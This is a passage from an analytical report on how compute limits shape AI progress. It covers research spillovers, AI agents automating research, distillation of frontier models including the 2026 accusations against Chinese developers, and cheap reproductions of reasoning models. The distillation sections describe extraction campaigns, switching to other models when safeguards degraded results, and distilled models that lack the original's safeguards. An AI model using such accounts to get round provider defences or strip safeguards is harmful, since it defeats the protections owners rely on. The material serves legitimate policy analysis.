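The compute used per innovation grew 2.53-fold a year, though, leaving out the nine negligible cases (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). That is much faster than chips improved per dollar, so researchers were spending more money on each idea. If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will need about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer with 750 H100s would then need about six weeks per project, and could manage about eight a year if it used its chips for nothing else. Barnett writes that caps at the 2028 level might slow progress, although they would be 10 to 100 times below what companies used to train frontier models in 2025.

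These totals leave out most failed experiments, because researchers rarely publish them. They also miss many of the large-scale tests that show whether an idea holds up, which appear in later papers by other people. The catalogue omits the earlier work on which each idea built, all post-training methods, and anything that closed laboratories such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind have not published. If OpenAI's experiments took nine times as much compute as its final runs, the published experiments behind 36 successful methods account for a very small part of the compute a leading company uses.

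Barnett's figures could also overstate how much compute researchers need, because they measure what researchers used when chips were fairly plentiful. With fewer chips, researchers would probably run smaller tests and abandon weak ideas sooner. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the unpublished experimentation was necessary.

### Advances that pay off only in large runs

Barnett counted every innovation equally, but some are far more valuable than others, and the most valuable may be the hardest to recognise with few chips. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, call an advance "compute-independent" if it improves on the older method by a similar factor in small and large training runs. A "compute-dependent" advance helps in a large run but does little in a small one, or makes the model worse.

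Rotary position embedding is one of their compute-independent advances. A Transformer does not track word order by itself, so this method marks each token's position by rotating the lists of numbers that represent the token, which gives the network information about how far apart two tokens are. Their compute-dependent advances include sparse attention. In the attention step, a Transformer relates each token to all the earlier ones, and the computation required rises with the square of the text's length. Sparse attention relates each token to only some of the earlier ones, which saves a lot of computation on very long texts but can lose information on shorter ones.

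To test the distinction, the team trained nanoGPT, a small public copy of GPT-2, at two sizes, changing the method each time. They divided the number of training steps the unmodified model needed to reach a given prediction error by the number the modified model needed. A ratio above 1 means the change saved compute.

| Method | Type | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
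|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary position embedding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation (keeps numbers inside the network in a steady range) | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory when the model runs) | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The results point in the expected direction, but the evidence is weak. Neither of the dependent methods beat the unmodified model at either size, so the claim that they help in large runs is an extrapolation. The gains from the independent methods shrank as the model grew, although by definition they should have stayed about the same. Sanderson and colleagues, who lacked the compute for larger runs, also used tiny models and stopped training them long before they had finished learning.

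Gundlach and colleagues warn that developers with limited compute may never discover compute-dependent methods, because a method that helps greatly at scale can seem to help only a little in a small test. It might even look harmful, and then a researcher with few chips would drop it.

Something like this has already happened to a well-funded group. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a rule for dividing extra compute between a larger model and more training text. They had based it partly on models that were too small, and it gave too little weight to text. The error was barely noticeable at the sizes they had tested, and DeepMind researchers corrected it only in 2022. Barnett estimates that their experiments took about 10²³ FLOP, or more than a year of work for eight H100s.

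Still, developers may be able to discover a "compute-dependent" advance without the large amounts of compute needed to benefit from it. Sanderson and colleagues credit the Transformer with the biggest gain of any advance they reviewed, 20- to 50-fold, and its inventors needed only one machine. A small team could have made the same discovery, but it could not have learned how much the design would help in a run a thousand times larger.

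Developers with many chips probably also find more of the ideas that take little compute to test, because they can test more of them. In a 2025 interview that the team quotes, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, said the company's researchers try many ideas at small scale, keep the ones that work, and move them up through medium and large experiments. He expected automation to make this search much faster.

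A shortage of chips can also push a developer to pursue ideas that rivals with more chips neglect. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that companies with little compute may take a risk on unusual methods that save a lot of it, while a frontier company has more to lose if a huge training run fails. DeepSeek's method for reducing the memory that attention needs is one result. But Google and OpenAI, which have plenty of compute, produced the Transformer, the first scaling laws and the first reasoning models. Epoch thinks companies with more compute are more likely to find the next big idea, partly because they pay more for talent. Early-career researchers earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

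A shortage of chips probably delays the discovery of the largest advances or leaves it to the companies with the most chips. This supports the optimists' case only if those companies keep their findings secret.

### Copying other people's ideas

A follower can copy an algorithm such as the Transformer by reading the paper, hiring somebody who worked on it, or reconstructing it from hints. Economists call the benefits one company gets from another's research "spillovers". AI developers seem especially quick to pick them up once a rival has shown that something is possible.

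The clearest case is DeepMind's AlphaFold 2. DeepMind showed its results months before it published the method. Knowing only the outline of the network, a small team of academics built a rival called RoseTTAFold within seven months. On a standard measure of how closely predicted protein shapes match real ones, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% and AlphaFold 2 about 90%, according to Epoch AI's reading of a published chart. The academics trained their program for four weeks on 64 V100s, a chip two generations older than the H100. Epoch estimates that this took 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, about half its estimate for AlphaFold 2.

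The two teams published their papers on the same day in July 2021, and after that nobody needed to reconstruct their methods. Epoch estimates that training AlphaFold 2 took 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, thirty times the figure Pilz and colleagues give for AlphaFold. If Epoch is right, eight H100s could train AlphaFold 2 in about twelve days, which a university laboratory could still manage.

Reasoning models spread just as fast. Several other developers had their own within months of OpenAI announcing o1, the first such model, and some used several times less training compute. Epoch has also heard, though only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of the announcement.

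Epoch AI nevertheless doubts that spillovers let a company overcome a tenfold disadvantage in compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Even if a follower understood a new method on the day of its release, it would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving meanwhile. Leaders also gain from spillovers, because they read the open literature and hire researchers from smaller laboratories. Spillovers look moderate in other industries. By one estimate, a company's market value rises by 2 to 3% when firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%.

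Those are good reasons to doubt that followers will overtake the frontier, but a follower does not need to overtake it to gain one particular ability. RoseTTAFold was worse than AlphaFold 2 and arrived later, but it gave outsiders most of the same ability with about half the compute.

Epoch's most useful point against easy copying is that MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, although they can read everything other companies publish. Papers seldom contain every detail that matters, and a follower has to find out which choices work with its own data and chips. Suppose a follower's experiments take nine times as much compute as its final run, as OpenAI's apparently did. With a fixed number of chips and a fixed schedule, it must wait until the compute requirement has fallen another tenfold. That takes about 15 months if the requirement falls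 6-fold a year, and 10 months if it falls 16-fold. A company copying a known method should need fewer experiments than its inventor, so these delays are probably near the upper end.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), a study of how models with small budgets catch up, acknowledges that secrecy could add substantially to the delay. But these models still catch up in the long run as long as some progress is still shared across the whole field.

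### When AI agents do the research

Until recently, a company with more chips could run more experiments, but people still had to think of them. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks such as writing and testing code with little supervision, are starting to change that. Anthropic reported that between March and August 2026 the share of its research and development done by AI with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26% (cited in Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

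Agents run on chips, so compute can now supply research labour as well as run experiments. If models reach the level of expert AI researchers and cost about as much to run as today's, Chan and colleagues estimate that one frontier developer's chips could do the work of at least millions of top human researchers, whereas leading companies now employ thousands. This makes the optimists' second argument much stronger. A developer with a tenth of the chips would have a tenth of the automated researchers, and hiring brilliant people could no longer make up the difference.

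Whether millions of automated researchers would produce proportionally more ideas depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. In its basic model, research labour and compute are strong substitutes, so better thinking could make up for a shortage of experiments. When the model accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, the elasticity falls to about zero, which means extra researchers are no use without extra compute. Most of the automated researchers would then be waiting for chips to test their ideas.

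The two results come from the same limited data, and the choice between them depends on whether small experiments can predict what works in large ones. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Researchers may learn little about frontier models from small tests, as the 2020 rule for dividing compute showed, but they can already extrapolate some results from very small runs and might learn to do it better. If they do, developers with few chips would also benefit, because they could search for new methods on the hardware they have.

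One experiment suggests that spending on agents currently reaches diminishing returns very quickly. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had agents try to speed up the training of nanoGPT, a task on which human programmers also compete. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found some improvements cheaply, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at an estimated cost of about $2,500 per 1% of extra speed. On this evidence, a small developer can already afford nearly all the improvements that agents can find on such a task, and a large one gains little by running more agents. But the agents' results come from a single run on a very small model, and newer agents may not level off so early.

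Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how close AI companies are to the point where better models speed up research enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or chips. They measure models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores. Raising a model's score by one point takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency, which in the past has taken roughly 15% more research effort. This feedback would therefore sustain itself if each extra point made research at least 15% more productive.

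They estimate the actual figure from the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and the later Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive, which works out to about 9% per point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. The fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, so the true figure per point is probably lower, though it also seems to be rising. If it passes 15%, the companies with the best models could start to widen their lead in algorithms even without buying more chips, and they would have strong reasons not to publish what their agents found.

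Agents should also make copying easier, because they do best on well-defined tasks with a clear test of success, and reimplementing a published method is one. According to Chan and colleagues, the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days. They are weaker at working out why an experiment went wrong, which is much of the work of getting somebody else's method to run properly. GPT-6, for instance, still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can solve.

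## Training on a stronger model's answers

A developer with few chips can skip part of this research if someone else has trained a stronger model and lets outsiders query it. The developer saves the stronger model's answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Researchers call this distillation, the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. Distillation threatens the optimists' argument when the teacher belongs to a company with far more chips, because that argument depends on developers being unable to get around the compute requirement by copying.

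### How a student model learns

The developer first chooses questions, often in an area where the student is weak, such as programming or competition mathematics. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning written out, which gives the student many steps to imitate. Then it filters the answers. A program can check a mathematical result against the known one or run code, and another model can score answers that have no simple test. Finally, the developer trains the student on the remaining answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The student is usually a base model, which has finished its first and largest training stage, or a model with some further training.

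Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described the classic form of the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). It suits models that choose among a fixed set of answers, such as labels for photographs. The model gives each label a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose a teacher scores a picture of a dog 8 for "dog", 5 for "wolf" and 0 for "car". The student would learn from an ordinary label only that the picture shows a dog, but the teacher's probabilities also show that it looks much more like a wolf than a car. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) explains that high probabilities for several labels suggest that an image lies near the boundary between them.

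A trained teacher is usually so confident that the other probabilities almost vanish. Hinton and his co-authors therefore divided each score *z* by a number *T*, called the temperature, before converting it:

*p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)*

At *T* = 1, the three scores become 95.2%, 4.7% and 0.03%. At *T* = 4 they become 62%, 29% and 8%, so the student has much more to learn from. The student computes its own softened probabilities, and training moves them towards the teacher's. A second term rewards the student for the correct label. In the notation of *KDExplainer* (2021), with a factor *T*² from the 2015 paper, the quantity that training reduces is

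*loss = α × CE(correct label, student) + (1 − α) × T² × KL(softened teacher, softened student)*

CE, the cross-entropy, is small when the student gives the correct label a high probability. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart. The number α sets the balance between the two terms. Softening weakens the second term's influence on the weights by a factor of about *T*², so multiplying that term by *T*² compensates. Hinton and his co-authors kept the first term because a small student typically can't match the teacher exactly, and it helps if the student's errors lean towards the correct answer.

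A language model also chooses from a fixed set, the tokens in its vocabulary, so the same loss could work one token at a time. But it requires the teacher's probabilities, and companies that sell access to a model don't reveal enough of them, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article on an AI blog whose author works on the open Olmo models. Most distillation today uses only the teacher's text:

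*loss = −Σ_t log q(x_t | question, x_1 … x_(t−1))*

Here *x_t* is the token at position *t* in the teacher's answer, and *q* is the probability the student assigns to it. This is the ordinary loss for training a language model, with the teacher's text in place of human text.

Training on only the teacher's text loses less information than one might expect. If the teacher picks each token at random from its own probabilities, the student's average loss on those tokens approaches the cross-entropy with the teacher's full probabilities at *T* = 1 as the number of answers grows. A developer who has only the text therefore has the same training target, but needs more examples to get close to it. Filtering the answers deliberately changes the target, because the student then sees mostly the teacher's successes.

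### Why it takes so little compute

The teacher's developer has already paid for the search that found the good answers, including the failed attempts in reinforcement learning and the experiments that showed which training recipe to use. The student's developer can train on the answers without paying for that search.

Producing the answers also takes a lot of computing time on the chips that run the teacher model. Interconnects reports that the Olmo 3 project used millions of chip-hours on the Frontier supercomputer, plus donated cloud credits, to generate training text with other models. A company that buys answers through an online service pays for what it uses and doesn't need a cluster for this step. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a developer can keep the answer to an expensive query and train on it more than once.

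A project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University shows how little training a student model can need. The researchers published *O1 Replication Journey* in November 2024, about ten weeks after OpenAI announced o1. They selected about 5,000 answers and translated them with another OpenAI model, which gave them 10,750 examples in two languages. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on these examples. The fine-tuned model beat o1-preview, the early version of o1, on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students.

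The 6 × parameters × tokens rule gives a rough idea of the compute. If each example had 5,000 tokens, which is an assumption, one pass through the data would take

*6 × 72 billion × 10,750 × 5,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP*

Eight H100s at 35% of their peak speed could do that in under two and a half hours, although a model this size might need a second server to have enough memory. Alibaba's original training run for Qwen2.5-72B took more than 300,000 times as much computation.

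The student may not have overtaken its teacher, though. Reuters names the teacher as o1, but *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a survey of attempts to reproduce o1, names the smaller o1-mini, which also beat o1-preview on this examination. The examination is narrow, and a model that does well on it may be no better at anything else. The survey also describes Open-o1, a project in which two much smaller models improved on reasoning tests after training on long worked answers, so a student seems to learn more than its teacher's style.

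### The accusations and the Chinese replies

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of using millions of requests to extract billions of tokens from the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies say the Chinese government was probably aware of this, and they call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". They say Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, the agencies also accuse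 Z.ai of distilling billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

The advisory lists Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but all three came out after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. They could have contributed to later updates of R1 or V3 but not to the original R1, which caused the alarm in Washington. Others on the list, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, came out early enough to have contributed to the original.

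Anthropic has published more specific numbers, and it can see traffic to its own models that outsiders can't. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), from February, the company attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese developers. In June it told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had run nearly 29 million between April and June, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. The counts in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, are much higher. The two reports give these figures:

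| Developer | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | – |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | – | over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

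Anthropic says Alibaba used the answers to help train versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of Qwen. The number of exchanges attributed to Alibaba is about 14,000 times the number of examples in the Shanghai project, but exchanges are not the same as training examples. Some developers also used Claude to grade answers, clean up data or write code for their own research. Nobody outside Anthropic, which competes with these companies, has checked how it attributed the traffic.

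The number of tokens is even less certain. Interconnects assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated that the February figures amounted to 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is 1 to 3% of the text Meta used to pretrain Llama 3.1 405B, but 7 to 20 times the size of the comparable fine-tuning set for Olmo 3. Under the same assumption, the September counts would amount to two to five trillion tokens. That is hard to reconcile with the "billions" in the advisory, so either the typical exchange was shorter than assumed or the agencies counted more narrowly.

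China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory the next day. According to the National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry called the accusations baseless and described distillation as a neutral technique that companies use worldwide. It added that American developers have disclosed distilling Chinese models, and accused Washington of a double standard. It threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, according to its *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

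After the June accusation, Tian Feng, a former dean of the research institute of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the state newspaper Global Times that Anthropic's claims were an attempt to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). In its September report, Anthropic also accused SenseTime, saying it had bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude.

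The best evidence that the practice is widespread comes from Chinese documents. Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and traced distillation from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. The Straits Times carried its report in November 2026 as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refining and scoring it before training smaller Qwen models. Researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to generate plans for teams of AI agents, and trained a smaller model on them.

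Reuters found that government documents encourage distillation for industry, but found no instructions for companies to distil American models. In July 2026, American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. The regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

Both governments therefore accept that Chinese developers distil, but disagree about whether doing so is wrong when the teacher model's owner forbids it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' output to build competing models. Distillation itself is legal, and developers elsewhere, including in the United States, also use it.

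### How much of China's progress distillation explains

A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that the campaigns were serious but "do not fully explain" the progress, because distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent (Chan, 2026). He also credited more efficient models, smuggled chips, the use of computers abroad, and original Chinese work such as DeepSeek's method for reducing the computing resources that attention requires.

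Interconnects doubted in February that distillation was crucial even in the later stages of training, where it should help most. It judged DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter. That was reasonable at the time, but Anthropic has since reported 80 times as many from DeepSeek in two weeks. The article's other objections don't depend on the count. Some skills transfer much better than others, and researchers have seen student models get worse after training on a particular teacher model's answers, for reasons that are hard to predict. Turning millions of answers into useful training data also takes its own research.

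Anthropic says that in its own experiments, training on fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected produced "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. It doesn't say how large the uplift was or how good the student model was beforehand. A convincing test would be to train the same model twice, once with the teacher's answers and once without, and only the Chinese developers can do that for their own models.

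Those who credit distillation with the largest share of Chinese progress have something to gain from that claim. Anthropic argues that observers wrongly treat this progress as proof that export controls have failed, when much of it depends on abilities taken from American models. If so, the controls might work better once the copying stops. But Anthropic's argument also implies that a developer with fewer chips can get close to the frontier by copying, which the optimists assume it can't.

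Calling distillation the "main reason" may also be too strong, because the companies still trained their own base models on trillions of tokens, which took compute, data and engineers. But "one factor" may be too weak for particular skills, especially carrying out long tasks with software tools, which Interconnects considers the most valuable thing to learn from Claude. Distillation probably accounts for a large share of some recent gains in those skills and a smaller share of the abilities they build on.

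### What the student's developer still needs

A follower needs a base model before it can train on a stronger model's answers. The Shanghai team did not have to train one because Alibaba had published the weights of Qwen2.5-72B. A developer that wants a stronger base model than any it can download must itself pay for the largest part of training.

Training on the answers also takes some chips. Anthropic says that distilling at scale requires advanced chips, and later wrote of a "minimum threshold of compute" for doing it effectively. Neither document gives a number, but the earlier arithmetic allows a rough estimate. Suppose a student has 100 billion active weights and makes one pass through 400 billion tokens, the top of Interconnects' range for February. Training would take 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a hundredth of what Llama 3.1 405B took, and 750 H100s could finish in about 11 days. By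 this estimate, chip controls do far less to stop a company from training on the answers than from training the base model.

Reinforcement learning raises the compute requirement because a model learns from its own attempts, which another model's text can't replace. Interconnects says that generating these attempts accounts for most of the compute. A teacher model can still help by writing the problems or grading the attempts, and Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude as a grader. But the student model has to generate the attempts itself, so a developer short of chips can run fewer of them.

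A student model also tends to trail its teacher. Its training can't start until the teacher is available, and by then the teacher's developer usually has a better model in progress. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in September that because the Chinese distil American models, "they can never get ahead of us". In April, Kyle Chan estimated that the best Chinese models were several months or more behind American ones. This lag is consistent with Bessent's claim, but it may have other causes, including the chip shortage, so it doesn't measure the limits of distillation.

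A student model can sometimes surpass its teacher. Interconnects describes a period when Anthropic's mid-sized model, Claude Sonnet, was ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and attributes much of Sonnet's success to distillation from Opus. A student can get ahead by learning from several teachers with different strengths, or through further reinforcement learning. The author considers it unlikely, though not impossible, that a Chinese model will overtake the American frontier this way. For someone who wants one particular ability, trailing the teacher by a few months or a few points may not matter.

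### Refusing access to the teacher

Unlike reading a published paper, distillation depends on the teacher model's owner, who can refuse to provide answers. Anthropic reports no attempts to distil Claude Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. Owners of public models can turn away suspicious customers, limit their usage, or show only a summary of the model's reasoning. The American agencies also recommend giving suspected distillers subtly worse answers.

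In October, Anthropic said its new defences had cut the extraction of Claude's reasoning 10- to 100-fold by its own measurements, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*. The company also said it had turned away significant revenue, that some honest developers had to update their software, and that its filters could block up to 0.1% of legitimate requests. It expects the contest to continue and said it had not yet faced a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get round the new defences.

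One company blocking distillation is not enough when others sell similar models. Anthropic says Z.ai tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable 5, gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. Interconnects argues that distillation is almost impossible to prevent completely while companies sell access to their models, and that restricting chip sales would have far more effect. A company could offer its best model only inside its own products, but it would give up the large business of selling access to it.

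Refusing to answer dangerous questions doesn't solve the problem either. Anthropic found that a distilled model can help someone gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even if the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over to them. The distilled model also lacks the original's safeguards. Anthropic gives no figures, but if it is right, a model's owner would have to protect ordinary answers about mathematics and programming as well.

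The owner of a teacher model can't block access to it once its weights are published. The agencies' list of models that Moonshot distilled includes one such model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Anyone who downloads a model can run it and read all its probabilities, so the 2015 method becomes possible again. If a student model's weights are published, another developer can use it as a teacher.

An owner also cannot recall answers that somebody has already saved. A collection of 400 billion tokens takes up roughly 1.6 terabytes, and people can copy it as easily as a published paper. Anthropic says that resellers already trade in saved conversations with Claude. As better models appear, the collection becomes less useful for catching up with the best ones, but a later developer can use it just as well to match the model that wrote it, on whatever chips they can get.

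## Cheap copies of reasoning models and what their prices leave out

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, and kept the training method secret. Within five months, several other teams had published ways of getting similar results, and some reported costs of a few hundred dollars or less. Those costs cover only the last stage of making such a model, and somebody else had already paid for the earlier stages. If they covered every stage, a shortage of chips would do little to limit who could make a strong reasoning model.

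### Learning from checked attempts

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, came closest to OpenAI's results. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a form of reinforcement learning that uses questions with answers a program can check, without worked solutions from people. DeepSeek started with its own base model, V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and a program scored them by comparing mathematics answers with the known ones or by running code on test cases. Attempts also earned credit for following a set format.

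The training method, called GRPO, scores each attempt against the others at the same question:

*A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)*

Here *r_i* is the mark for attempt *i*, and *A_i* is its advantage. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The training program then changes the weights to increase

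*J = mean_i [min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i)] − β × KL*

where *ρ_i* is the probability that the updated model gives to attempt *i*, divided by the probability it had before. Increasing *J* makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. The clip function limits how much the program can gain from one large change, and the KL term penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself.

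If all 16 attempts at a question fail, they get the same mark and the model learns nothing from them. This kind of reinforcement learning therefore strengthens what the base model already gets right some of the time. DeepSeek makes a similar point about V3-Base, whose pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code. That text enabled it to produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then pick out the good ones.

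DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero with this method alone. Over 10,400 training steps, the model wrote about 5.3 million attempts. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew much longer as it learned to check and revise its work. But its answers mixed languages and were hard to read. To make R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand readable examples at the start. It then trained the model on about 800,000 more, most of them correct answers written by a partly trained version, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

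R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, and o1 scored 74.4%. R1 was slightly ahead on one competitive programming test, with 65.9% against 63.4%. It scored lower on graduate-level science questions, with 71.5% against 75.7%, and much lower on SimpleQA, a test of little-known facts, with 30.1% against 47.0%. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble reaching the service from mainland China. R1 reproduced most of o1's measured reasoning ability but much less of its knowledge. Since OpenAI never published its method, outsiders can't tell how similar it is to DeepSeek's.

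### TinyZero and Sky-T1

Small teams soon tried DeepSeek's method on much smaller models. *TinyZero* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to teach a 3-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family to solve multiplication problems and Countdown puzzles, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The team ran it on two GPUs and advertised a cost of under $30, but did not give the number of hours. The model learned to search for solutions and check its own work. A model with half a billion parameters did not learn to reason with the same method.

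TinyZero reproduced the way R1-Zero learns, but on tasks that a short conventional program can solve. Its developers gave no scores on general mathematics, science or programming tests. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) went somewhat further in the same week. They took a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that Alibaba had already specialised in mathematics, trained it on 8,000 mathematics problems, and reported strong results on difficult mathematics problems. They had run many of their experiments before DeepSeek released R1, so the idea did not depend entirely on DeepSeek's paper.

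Other teams skipped reinforcement learning and used distillation, fine-tuning an ordinary model on the reasoning traces (worked solutions) of an existing reasoning model.

NovaSky, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, built *Sky-T1* using traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's open-weight reasoning model. The team threw out wrong answers and tidied the rest with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, leaving 17,000 examples in mathematics, programming, science and puzzles. It then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba model the same size as QwQ but without special training in reasoning. The run took 19 hours on eight H100s and cost about $450 at a cloud company's prices.

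Sky-T1 scored 43.3% on the AIME, up from 16.7% for the model it started from and ahead of o1-preview's 40.0%. The exam has only 30 questions, so its lead over o1-preview was a single question. On graduate-level science questions, it scored 56.8%, against o1-preview's 75.2%. When the team added programming examples to a set of mathematics problems, the AIME score fell from 43.3% to 36.7%, and it recovered only after the team added harder problems of both kinds. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters improved only modestly, and those smaller than 32 billion often produced repetitive text.

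### How s1 works

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest recipe that would work. Their group, mainly from Stanford University and the University of Washington, began with 59,029 questions from 16 sources, including school competitions, science olympiads and Stanford's doctoral examinations in statistics. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a reasoning model that anyone could query online, wrote a reasoning trace and a solution for each.

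The researchers then discarded most of this collection, removing failed queries, badly formatted examples, and every question that either of two ordinary Qwen models could already answer. This left 24,496 questions, which they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet sort by subject. They repeatedly picked a subject at random and then a question from it, favouring questions with long reasoning traces, until they had 1,000 questions in 50 subjects.

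Claude graded only 53.6% of the final solutions as correct. The researchers kept the wrong ones because they wanted the student to learn how to reason through a problem, and the final answer mattered less for that. Replacing the carefully chosen questions with 1,000 picked at random, or only by length or variety, lowered the AIME score by about 30% on average. Training on all 59,000 gave no substantial improvement.

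Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven chip-hours. The researchers give no price, but at $2.50 per chip-hour the run would cost about $17, not counting queries to Gemini and Claude.

The researchers also found a way to control how long the finished model reasons, which they call budget forcing. A reasoning model normally writes a special marker when it finishes reasoning, then gives its answer. The software can insert that marker early to shorten the reasoning, or replace it with the word "Wait" to make the model continue. In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to stop. After the software added "Wait", the model reread the question, counted again and found three.

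Budget forcing raised s1's AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%, or from 15 correct answers to 17. The score levelled off after six forced continuations, and interrupting the model too often could send it into repetitive loops. Every extra "Wait" also makes the model more expensive to run. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) later tested budget forcing with up to 12 extensions, along with other ways of making models think longer, and found that more thinking does not yet reliably help with questions that depend on knowing facts.

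Muennighoff and colleagues report that s1 beat o1-preview on competition mathematics by up to 27%. That is a relative gain over o1-preview's 44.6% on the AIME, a difference of three or four questions. They measured s1's base model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, at 26.7% on the same test, while NovaSky measured it at 16.7%. That 10-point gap is nearly as large as s1's lead over o1-preview. On science questions s1 scored 59.6%, well below o1-preview's 73.3%, and the full o1 beat s1 on all three tests in the paper.

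### What the projects started with

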